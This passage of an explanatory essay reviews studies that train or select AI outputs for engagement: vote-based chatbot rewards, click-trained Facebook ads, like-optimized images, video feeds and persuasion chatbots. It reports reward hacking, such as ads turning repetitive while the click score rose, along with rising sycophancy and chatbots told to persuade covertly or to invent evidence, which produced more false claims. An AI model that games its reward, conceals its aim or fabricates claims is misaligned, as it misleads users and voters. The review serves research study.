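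The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paper suggests. According to the abstract, factuality fell in every condition, but in the paper's results all three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit. The scores are also hard to interpret. They look like log-probabilities, and if they are, a model might score worse partly because its style has moved away from that of the test's answers. The experiment also had no comparison group trained in the same way with an unrelated reward, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from Reddit's votes and how much from reinforcement learning on chat.

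Still, the direction of the result is plausible. Stanford had warned three years earlier that Reddit voters didn't necessarily prefer the more factual answer, and Meta's heart model was also poor at recognizing factual replies.

### A better predictor that made a worse teacher

Scott and Roberts also built a reward model that did see the subreddit and the posting time. It was better at predicting votes, ranking a rewarding comment above an unrewarding one 77% of the time instead of 75%. But the smaller Falcon model trained with it came out worse than the original on three of four measures:

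| Falcon 1B | Humor | Toxicity | Sycophancy | Stereotyping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.058 | 0.482 | −0.133 |
| Reward from text only | 0.514 | 0.041 | 0.383 | −0.239 |
| Reward from text, subreddit and time | 0.491 | 0.100 | 0.593 | −0.226 |

The researchers attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue instead of learning what its developers wanted. The subreddit and the time help predict a score, but a chatbot trying to earn more votes can change only its reply.

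As with Meta's heart model, the usual accuracy measures can hide this problem because they mostly compare comments on different posts instead of replies to the same one. Suppose one reward model correctly ranks comments from different posts 75% of the time and replies to the same post 65% of the time, while for a second model the figures are 77% and 58%. The second model would score higher on a standard test but give the chatbot worse guidance.

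There may also be a simpler cause. An ordinary chat prompt has no subreddit or posting time, so the second reward model presumably had to work without information it had learned to rely on, or with made-up values.

Timing can still be useful to developers. Stanford and Fein et al. used it to decide which comparisons were fair, then trained their models on the text, whereas Scott and Roberts gave timing to the model as a clue. Scott and Roberts compared only two models, each with one billion parameters. One of them, Pythia 1B, got slightly worse on humor and stereotyping but slightly better on toxicity and sycophancy.

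KARMA also has more basic limits. Its chatbots are small and old by 2026 standards. The reward model belongs to the same family as one of them, which may explain some of Llama's odd results. Scott and Roberts tested the chatbots on benchmarks, so they don't know whether people would find the replies better suited to a conversation.

### What models think will be popular

Instead of training a model on votes, a developer could ask a capable chatbot to write something popular. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. To keep popular questions from dominating, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels.

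For 900 of the questions, they took one real answer from each level and asked four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B) to write answers for the same levels, from "bottom-ranked" to "highly viral". They prompted the models to use their own understanding of what the platform's users like.

DeepSeek then scored every answer for logic (such as evidence and explicit reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readability and memorable phrasing). Its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions. These are the correlations between each score and an answer's level, for real answers and for the ones DeepSeek wrote:

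| | Real, subjective questions | Real, objective questions | DeepSeek, subjective | DeepSeek, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When asked for a more viral answer, DeepSeek added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning, which real voters didn't reward, even on objective questions. It also added emotion and memorable phrasing, which people do like. It seems to have treated a popular answer as one with more of all these features.

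For real answers, the correlations with votes are all weak. Expression has some correlation, while affect has hardly any. Goyal and colleagues found that voters in advice forums slightly favored formal prose and disfavored positive emotion. These results don't support the idea that a chatbot can become popular just by being more emotional.

The models were also poor at ranking answers that people had already voted on. Given four real answers to a question, they ranked the most popular one first between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A small predictor using the scores for logic, affect and expression picked the most popular answer 44% of the time. Another predictor, trained on the models' own answers and their intended levels, did no better than chance on real answers.

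Newer models make a similar mistake. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, studied notes that users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, add to misleading posts. A note's quality had almost no correlation with the likes, comments and reposts it received (−0.006). But quality did correlate with the popularity predicted by GPT-6 Astra (0.32), Gemini 3.1 (0.27) and DeepSeek-V4.1 (0.23), so the models overestimated how popular good notes would be.

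Training on real reactions helped far more than using a stronger model. When Fan and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to sort notes into those with no engagement, a little or a lot, it was right 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, also got 32% before training on 20,000 labeled notes and 66% afterward. Some of that improvement may come from learning which topics attract an audience, since this test compared notes on different posts.

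So a general-purpose chatbot may not be able to predict what will be popular. That would do little to stop a company that wants to optimize for popularity, because a platform has the user reactions it needs to train a model that can predict it.

### Removing the explanations

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers. In their method, Ontology-Masked Reasoning Autoencoding (OMRA), a model marks passages that explain too much, such as numbered steps and repeated justifications. The method then blanks out these passages and fills the gaps with shorter text, without changing the answer's position or facts. A final check looks for any remaining over-explanation.

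This reduced the average distance between the scores of AI answers and real answers by 54%. Showing the model one real answer from the same level reduced it by about 36%. OMRA's answers were also shorter, but shortening alone explained only part of the improvement on DeepSeek, the only model on which this was tested. The result is somewhat circular because DeepSeek both identified the passages to rewrite and scored the finished answers. Three other models checked 200 answers and found that the rewriting had added unsupported material to about 7% of them.

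In a more independent test, 100 university students compared AI answers with real ones and said which they would rather like or endorse:

| AI answers | Preferred to the real answer | 95% confidence interval | Judged more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 60.4% | 52.0–68.3% | 6.7% |
| Written with a real example | 63.4% | 55.0–71.1% | 25.4% |
| Corrected with OMRA | 67.4% | 59.0–74.8% | 31.1% |

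OMRA did best, but the intervals overlap so much that its lead could be due to chance. More surprisingly, students usually preferred the uncorrected answers to real ones, even though the uncorrected answers contain a lot of logic, which voters supposedly don't want.

One explanation is that the students had to choose between two answers side by side, while a visitor to Reddit can scroll past a long argument without voting. A careful answer may also take longer to write and so appear after most voters have left. Zhang and colleagues compared answers only within the same question, but they didn't apply a timing rule like Stanford's. They acknowledge that exposure, timing and the author's identity still affect the votes. Some of the gap they found may therefore exist because votes favor visible answers over good ones, rather than because models and people like different things.

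Posting the answers and counting votes would be a better test of popularity, but neither this study nor KARMA did so. Zhang and colleagues warn that using OMRA on a live site would require safeguards against manipulation and mass-produced content.

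## Ads and images generated to attract clicks and likes

Meta trained a language model to write ads that people click, gave it to thousands of advertisers and counted the clicks. The Reddit studies had no live test like this. Clicks are a more natural target for ads than for chatbots because advertisers openly want attention, though most want it only because some of it leads to sales.

A company can use an engagement predictor to train a generator, as Meta did with ads, or only to rank the generator's output. Ranking affects what people see in one feed, while training changes what the generator produces wherever people use it. Researchers from Adobe and several universities have trained an image generator on predicted likes. OpenAI and Meta have described only ranking for their feeds of AI-generated video.

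### How Meta trained a model on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Each ad can run with up to five versions. The first model behind the tool, launched in November 2023, imitated examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which was made by taking an improved imitation model with 7 billion parameters and training it further with reinforcement learning on clicks.

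Clicks depend on the picture, the product and the audience as well as the wording. To isolate the wording, the team compared texts that advertisers had written themselves for the same ad, with everything else kept the same. In each pair, the team labeled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) "preferred". The dataset had about 7 million pairs of English texts, and each text had at least 2,000 views. The team then trained a reward model on these pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

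Comparing two texts for the same ad avoids a fault of Meta's heart model, which could do well by recognizing a conversation's topic. The team also tried a model that predicted the click-through rate of single texts, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The pairs weren't a perfect experiment because Facebook's software was already searching for the most successful version while it collected the data, so two texts may have reached somewhat different people.

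Reinforcement learning then maximized the average of

click score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − α × length

where length is the number of tokens in the ad and α is the price of each one. The team added the length term because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Suppose that α = 0.005 and the KL penalties are equal. A 90-token ad with a click score of 1.3 earns 0.85, while a 60-token ad with a score of 1.2 earns 0.90, so the shorter ad wins.

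The length penalty didn't prevent every kind of reward hacking. After a certain number of training steps, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive even though the click score kept rising. To choose a version of the ad generator from before that point, the team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preference judgments.

### Why a weak predictor was good enough

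On pairs it wasn't trained on, the reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Part of the problem is noise in the labels. If a text has a true click-through rate of 3%, then 2,000 views bring about 60 clicks, give or take 8. If the other text in the pair has a true rate of 3.15% and also gets 2,000 views, it will get more clicks only about 61% of the time. Even someone who always knew which text was better would agree with labels like these only that often. Many of Meta's pairs presumably had more views or larger differences, so the real limit on agreement was probably higher.

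A small edge also adds up when there are many texts to choose from. If predicted scores and click rates are both normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, then

accuracy on pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the tool generates N texts and keeps the one with the highest score, then

expected gain = ρ × lead of the best of N × standard deviation of click rates

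where the lead is how far the top score exceeds the average, in standard deviations. Say that the click rates of different texts for one ad have a standard deviation of 10% of their average. The best of five leads by 1.16, which gives about 2.5% more clicks. The best of 100 leads by 2.51, which gives about 5.5% more.

The predictor gets 43 of every 100 comparisons wrong, but that matters less over thousands of ads than for a single ad. Reinforcement learning differs from choosing from 100 candidates, but it also makes high-scoring wording more common. The calculation assumes that the texts still resemble the ads in the training data, which was presumably no longer true when longer training made AdLlama repetitive.

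### The test on 35,000 advertisers

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers who created about 640,000 ad versions. It randomly gave roughly half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. Before Jiang and colleagues adjusted for advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics, the gap was 13%. The adjusted figure is more cautious, and even a gain of a few percent is hard to achieve on a platform that Meta has tuned for years.

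Better writing may not explain all of the 6.7% gain in click rate. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more versions (19.9 on average instead of 16.8) for about the same number of ads. Facebook shows the more successful versions more often, so having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. However, only about a quarter of the advertisers had used the tool's suggestions before the test, and using them during it was optional. The 6.7% is an average that includes ads with no AI text, so the effect on ads that did use it was probably larger.

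The experiment compared reinforcement learning with imitation. It had no third group with a model trained on advertisers' or readers' ratings, so it can't show whether clicks are a better training signal than approval.

### What the click rate leaves out

Meta's test measured clicks, views, ads and ad versions. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they don't report sales or profits. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal.

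Suppose an ad gets 33 clicks per 1,000 views instead of 31, but each click is 6% less likely to lead to a purchase. Sales would stay about the same. A vague, intriguing line could have this effect by attracting people who would have skipped the ad if they had known what it was selling. An advertiser who paid per click would then pay more for about the same sales.

Meta also didn't measure whether the ads were accurate. The reward model can't detect a false claim that a mattress lasts 20 years, and the training objective doesn't penalize one. Advertisers must select each suggestion before it runs, so they can remove false claims, but some may not mind exaggerations about their own products. Researchers have studied this risk in simulated sales competitions. They could study it on Facebook by checking the accuracy of a sample of ads from both groups and asking buyers some weeks later whether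 they regretted their purchases.

One advertiser's extra clicks may be taken from another. Suppose two rival furniture shops each get 31 clicks per 1,000 views, and one then uses AdLlama's text and takes a click from the other. The totals become 32 and 30, a difference of 6.7%, although people click no more often than before. This probably didn't distort Meta's result much, because the test covered a small fraction of Facebook's advertisers and direct rivals would seldom both have been in it. But advertisers outside the test may have lost clicks, and the researchers didn't measure that. If every advertiser used AdLlama, the average gain could be well below 6.7%.

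Jiang and colleagues want future versions to balance clicks against creativity, the variety of ads on the platform and how well the model follows an advertiser's instructions. They also suggest weighting the predicted click rate by the chance that an advertiser will choose the text. That would add advertisers' approval to the engagement target, but Facebook's users would still influence the reward only by clicking.

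AdLlama learned from ads written by people, in a single round of training. The researchers propose training later versions on the clicks that the model's own ads receive. This could help the model keep up with new trends, but it would also give it more chances to find wording that earns clicks for bad reasons.

### Whether approved images get more likes

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture that fits the prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To learn which pictures people prefer, researchers ask them to choose between images, much as annotators choose between two chatbot replies. Researchers trained the preference model ImageReward on 136,892 pairs and another, PickScore, on nearly a million rankings by 6,394 users. Developers can use either model's scores to compare image generators or to train them.

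The people making these choices were mostly creating images themselves. A company that posts a picture cares more about the people who scroll past it. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, tested whether the two groups prefer the same images. They collected 168 million tweets that 10,135 company accounts posted between 2007 and 2023, and selected about 838,000 examples with images. They compared likes within each account, so that a dull photo from a famous brand wouldn't automatically beat a good one from a small firm.

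These are the correlations between various scores and an image's likes:

| Score | Correlation with likes |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.03 |
| CLIP score (how well the image matches its text) | 0.04 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.07 |
| PickScore | 0.07 |
| Human Preference Score | 0.07 |
| GPT-4V, shown five examples | 0.13 |
| EngageNet, without the company or date | 0.45 |
| EngageNet | 0.62 |

EngageNet, a model the researchers trained to predict likes, accounts for 39% of the variation in likes, compared with about 0.5% for PickScore.

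This comparison exaggerates the disagreement between approval and engagement. PickScore learned to compare images, but the tweets advertise many kinds of products and services. A photo announcing a free giveaway will get likes whatever it looks like. EngageNet also received the company's name and the date, which could reveal a popular season or campaign. The fairest test would compare similar images from the same account. Khurana and colleagues show such pairs, posted within 45 days of each other, in which the approval scores favored the less popular image, but there are too few examples to show how often that happens.

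A like is also a judgment, so it is closer to approval than a click is. The study therefore partly compares the tastes of people who make images with those of people who see a brand's tweets. The number of likes also depends on how many people saw the tweet, and Twitter didn't give the researchers view counts.

### Training an image generator on likes

Khurana and colleagues had to correct EngageNet before using it as a reward, because it used the company and the date, which an image generator can't change. Scott and Roberts had a similar problem with a reward model that used the subreddit and posting time. Khurana and colleagues took a quarter of the more popular tweets, replaced each image with an unrelated one and gave these examples low scores. This raised EngageNet's correlation with likes only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.62, but it taught the model to penalize images that didn't fit the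 tweet.

The researchers then tried to make generated images more popular. Their simplest method changed only the prompt. For each image with few likes, they searched the descriptions of popular images for the most similar one and used it as the prompt instead. A living room with a couch, a table and a rug might gain large windows. Predicted engagement rose by an average of about 10.5% across 13 generators. (The researchers' figure of 12.4% also includes real photographs.) Part of the gain may come from drawing a more attractive subject, and that part won't help a company that has to advertise a small, dark room.

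The other methods trained the generator itself, an early version of Stable Diffusion. One fine-tuned it on popular images. Another used reinforcement learning, treating each step of noise removal as an action and scoring the finished picture with EngageNet. These are the results on prompts from popular tweets:

| Images | Predicted engagement (0–100) | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
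| Original generator | 56.1 | 5.20 | 17.35 |
| Fine-tuned on popular images | 62.0 | 4.81 | 17.31 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 58.3 | 5.18 | 17.41 |
| Real images from the tweets | 91.0 | 5.10 | 20.95 |

Fine-tuning raised predicted engagement more, by about 10%, but lowered the aesthetic score by 0.39, eight times the difference between real images with many likes and real images with few. Reinforcement learning raised predicted engagement by about 4% and hardly affected the aesthetic score. PickScore barely changed in either case.

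Training on engaging images also made the generator use common marketing techniques for persuasion, such as appeals to social life and group identity. A feed that ranks images can only favor such pictures if someone has already made them, but a trained generator can add these techniques even when a user asks only for a picture of a watch.

The researchers estimated the engagement of these generated images with a version of EngageNet rather than measuring it with real viewers. They had trained this version on all their data, including the test set, so its correlation of 0.87 with real likes doesn't show how well it predicts likes for new images. The training data also included the popular images used for fine-tuning, so the model might be biased toward any generator that imitated them.

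*Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, ranked the two methods in the opposite order. It found that fine-tuning on popular images made Stable Diffusion worse, while reinforcement learning improved it. By 2025 the team had rebuilt the dataset and replaced the judge, which had scored images from written descriptions of their colors and objects instead of from the images themselves. Because the ranking reversed, a company would be wise to test both methods on real viewers.

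The results for larger generators weaken the claim that people's stated preferences predict likes poorly. Another team had trained Stable Diffusion XL on people's stated preferences between images. On prompts from less popular tweets, the trained version's images had a predicted engagement of 51.4, compared with 49.1 for the ordinary version, a gain of 4.6%. On the same prompts, reinforcement learning on predicted engagement had raised the older generator's score by only 3.7%. The generators are too different for a strict comparison, but training on stated preferences seems to have raised predicted engagement.

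Using a better generator helped more than training for engagement. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 50.7 on those prompts without the researchers' engagement training, while the best engagement-trained version of the old generator scored 43.1.

### What Sora and Vibes said they optimized

In September 2025, OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed of AI-generated videos. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had already warned of an "RL-optimized slop feed" that sucks everyone in, PC Gamer reported. The phrase could mean a recommender that finds addictive videos or a generator that learns to make them. OpenAI's published rules for its new app, Sora, covered the recommender.

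In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed," and said it had designed the app to maximize creation, not consumption. By default, the feed favored people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the user was likely to use as inspiration. Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted to see, and the app periodically polled them about their well-being.

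OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that the ranking could use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something and the creator's number of followers. The app could also use a person's ChatGPT history unless they turned this off. OpenAI used such signals to predict whether someone would like to see a video and "riff off of" it. The list didn't include weights, so outsiders couldn't tell how much a remix counted compared with a view.

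A ranking that favors remixes still optimizes for engagement, since, as Gizmodo pointed out, time spent creating is also time spent in the app. Remixes can also spread an idea from person to person, much like Facebook's chains of reshares. A ranking based on remixes would tend to favor a joke that anyone can repeat with their own face over a beautiful film that leaves viewers with nothing to add. Still, making a video with friends is probably a better use of time than watching strangers' videos, so OpenAI's target may have been better than viewing time.

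Meta was less specific, saying in *Introducing Vibes* (2025) that the feed would make it easier to find creative inspiration and try the company's video tools. The announcement, as quoted in Thurrott's *Meta AI App Gets New “Vibes” Feed of AI-Generated Content*, also said the feed would become more personalized over time. heise's *Meta Vibes* adds that watching a video for longer makes similar ones more likely to appear, so viewing time was at least one factor in Meta's ranking.

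People seem to have used the two apps differently. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reported that Sora was far more popular and that its fans spent a surprising amount of time making videos, while Vibes suited people who just wanted to watch. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits how the feeds work, since Sora's favors remixes and Vibes' responds to viewing time.

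OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions of the Sora and Vibes feeds cover how the companies choose which videos to show, but not how they train their video generators. A ranking can still change what people make, because users copy popular videos and a remix button makes copying easy. A company could go further by fine-tuning its generator on the most popular videos, as Khurana and colleagues did with images. A feed like these would supply both the videos and people's reactions to them.

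### Why Sora closed

Altman said OpenAI would make major changes to Sora or shut it down if users didn't feel, six months after the launch, that it had improved their lives, according to Maginative's *OpenAI launches Sora 2*. OpenAI shut it down in March 2026, close to the six-month mark but apparently for other reasons, and it has been unavailable since 26 April.

*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sora used too much computing power. Its headline also says OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason" Altman deleted TikTok, which he had found addictive while researching it for Sora. The computing explanation is more convincing. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes a broader cull of "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, also mentions trouble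 keeping users. Neither computing demands nor trouble keeping users concerns users' well-being, so the closure isn't evidence that Sora failed Altman's test.

In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a startup that wanted to turn it into a tool for professional filmmakers. 杨 (2026) says in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* that the startup's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former head of research. The two sides hadn't settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights.

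Vibes outlasted Sora, and in July 2026 Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* still described a Vibes app alongside Meta AI. According to another Meta help page, people can post only AI-generated videos, the posts are public and appear in both apps' feeds, and other users can remix them.

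## Political chatbots trained on a persuasion score

A political campaign can count clicks on its ads, but it mostly wants to change people's minds. Researchers measure that change by asking people their opinion before and after a conversation. If a reward model learns to predict how far opinions move, a developer can use its score to make a chatbot more persuasive, just as Meta used predicted clicks to get more clicks.

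In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a reward model and tested it on people. They recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific, a website for paid online research. Many took part more than once, so the paper reports 76,977 participants across three experiments.

### Measuring a change of mind

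Each participant read one of 707 political proposals, such as lifting the UK's two-child cap on benefits. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the scale of the second answer and averaged the three.

Participants then chatted with one of 19 language models, which ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The model was instructed to persuade them to support the proposal without revealing that aim. Afterwards, they answered the same three questions. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, adjusted for participants' initial answers. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved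 by 50 and the rest did not move.

A conversation with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message that the same model wrote. These are the effects of changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
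| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Choosing Llama models' replies with the reward model | +2.3 |
| Choosing proprietary models' replies with the reward model | +0.6 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |

The benefit of scale was clearest among the open models, which the researchers had all fine-tuned for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable benefit among proprietary models, probably because companies' methods differ so much after the initial stage of training.

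The figure in the last row is the largest, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused it. The newer GPT-4o dates from about the same time as GG, the version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that OpenAI was by then training GPT-4o on users' votes. If so, training for approval might have made the model more persuasive as a side effect, but the experiment can't test this guess.

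Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points, much less than fears about targeted propaganda would suggest. The models received people's initial ratings and written reasons, and in later experiments also their age, party, education and other details. The 0.4-point gain measures only the benefit of having this information in advance, because a chatbot without it can still respond to what the user says.

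### How the reward model chose replies

The team trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cutting each into pieces that ended after the first turn, the second turn and so on. A version of GPT-4o learned to predict from each piece how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the user's next message, whether the user would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the user would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent overfitting, but the team cared only about the persuasion prediction.

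Suppose a user opposes lifting the benefit cap and writes that parents should budget for their children. The chatbot drafts 12 possible replies. The reward model might predict a final shift of 9 points for a reply with a statistic about child poverty, 6 points for one with a story about a family, and 4 points for one that asks a question. The user sees only the reply with the statistic. When the user answers, the chatbot drafts another 12 replies, and the reward model scores them based on the longer conversation. In the third experiment, the chatbot drafted 20 replies each time instead of 12.

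This is best-of-N sampling, which Chai also used to keep people talking. The gains varied widely:

| Model | Effect without the reward model | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The last four rows come from the third experiment. In the second, the reward model gave GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o no measurable benefit.

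Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that proprietary models gained less because their candidate replies were too similar. The formula for choosing among ads supports this explanation. Halving the variation among replies halves the expected gain, while increasing the number of replies from 12 to 20 raises it by only about 15%, because the best reply's lead over the average grows from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations.

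Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, and the reward model made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations brought it only to 6.7 points. To reach 9.0, it needed a specially trained GPT-4o to score 12 replies at every turn. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match massive proprietary ones, which understates the computing power this method used. A smaller reward model might work too, but the team didn't try one.

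The result may also understate what a determined campaign could do. The reward model always selected from replies written under the same instructions, so it couldn't switch from storytelling to statistics when that would have worked better. The team also didn't use reinforcement learning, which would optimize the chatbot much more strongly for the persuasion score. That could produce larger gains or lead the chatbot to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as version 12 of Meta's characters did.

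### Facts, stories and long conversations

The team randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The table shows how they did in the third experiment. A claim is any statement that a fact-checker could check, and "deep canvassing" means drawing out the user's own views before offering arguments:

| Instructions | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt | Claims per conversation | User messages per conversation |
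|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Any mix of the strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Debate | +1.2 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Basic ("be as persuasive as you can") | 0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Storytelling | −0.8 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Social norms | −0.9 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Appeals to the user's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Deep canvassing | −3.5 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

Of the eight instructions, deep canvassing kept people writing the longest but persuaded them the least, so a developer who chose by conversation length would have picked the least effective one. The reward model made conversations more persuasive but shorter. People sent Llama 3.1 8B an average of 5.4 messages without it and 4.8 with it. Adding fine-tuning cut this to 4.2 messages, with about the same persuasive effect as the reward model alone.

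Persuasion overlapped more with approval. When the reward model chose the Llama models' replies, people agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, by 3.3 points out of 100. But a chatbot can also persuade people who dislike it, as an attack ad can. The experiments didn't measure whether people shared the arguments or used the chatbot again.

Across all three experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that packing in information is a key reason why AI persuades. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The social-norms instructions produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and persuaded slightly less, perhaps because learning that other people support a policy is a weak reason to support it. And the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models.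 At 0.3 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 of its 2.3-point gain, so most of the gain must have come from some other improvement in the replies.

### Do false claims persuade?

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with the average rating of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims above 50, the team's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

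Accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, the figures were 72% and 82%. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

The study also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they started out opposed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average chatbot made 5.6, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

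Perhaps falsehoods persuade because a made-up statistic can be more striking than a real one. Or perhaps a model that has to produce 20 facts about rail funding runs out of accurate ones and fills the rest of the list with guesses, in which case the errors accompany the persuasion but don't cause it.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever a lie might work better than the truth. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instructions to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test is weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. With ten claims per conversation, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations.

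Comparing all the conditions in the third experiment gives better evidence. An accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and an inaccurate one with almost none. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations also made the Llama models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The errors therefore look like a byproduct, which is mildly encouraging because a developer could in principle remove them and keep most of the persuasion. But a campaign that rewards only persuasion has no reason to remove them, and false claims misinform voters whether or not they persuade them.

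### Persuading people out of false beliefs

The clearest evidence that accurate arguments can persuade comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in these theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief fell most when the AI offered relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence, and that rapport, stories and appeals to empathy mattered less.

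The effect persisted when the researchers revealed the AI's aim, framed the exchange as a debate or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. It also persisted when they halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. This seems to conflict with the political experiments, where conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, and persuasion rose with the number of claims. A likely reason for the difference is that someone who believes in a conspiracy often relies on a few specific pieces of evidence, so one good answer to each may be enough. A view on immigration or taxes rests on many considerations, so additional claims may continue to persuade.

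The same skill can also spread false beliefs, since other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Facts make it somewhat easier to persuade people of true claims in these conversations, but people can still end up believing false ones.

Warnings may help people resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 of the proposals on which chatbots had done well in the earlier experiments. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions, which reduced persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that warnings about political bias had a similar effect in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists against people's misconceptions, so a warning that makes people distrust a chatbot can also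 make them resist good arguments.

### Against debaters, and for real petitions

Two follow-up studies in 2026 reproduced the link between information and opinion change, but one of them found that it didn't extend to action.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had time to research their topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

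The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. For another group, they slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages to human length. The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. The restricted AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns and the unrestricted AI's 6.5, so the AI hadn't been winning by holding people's attention for longer. The restriction reduced speed and length together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

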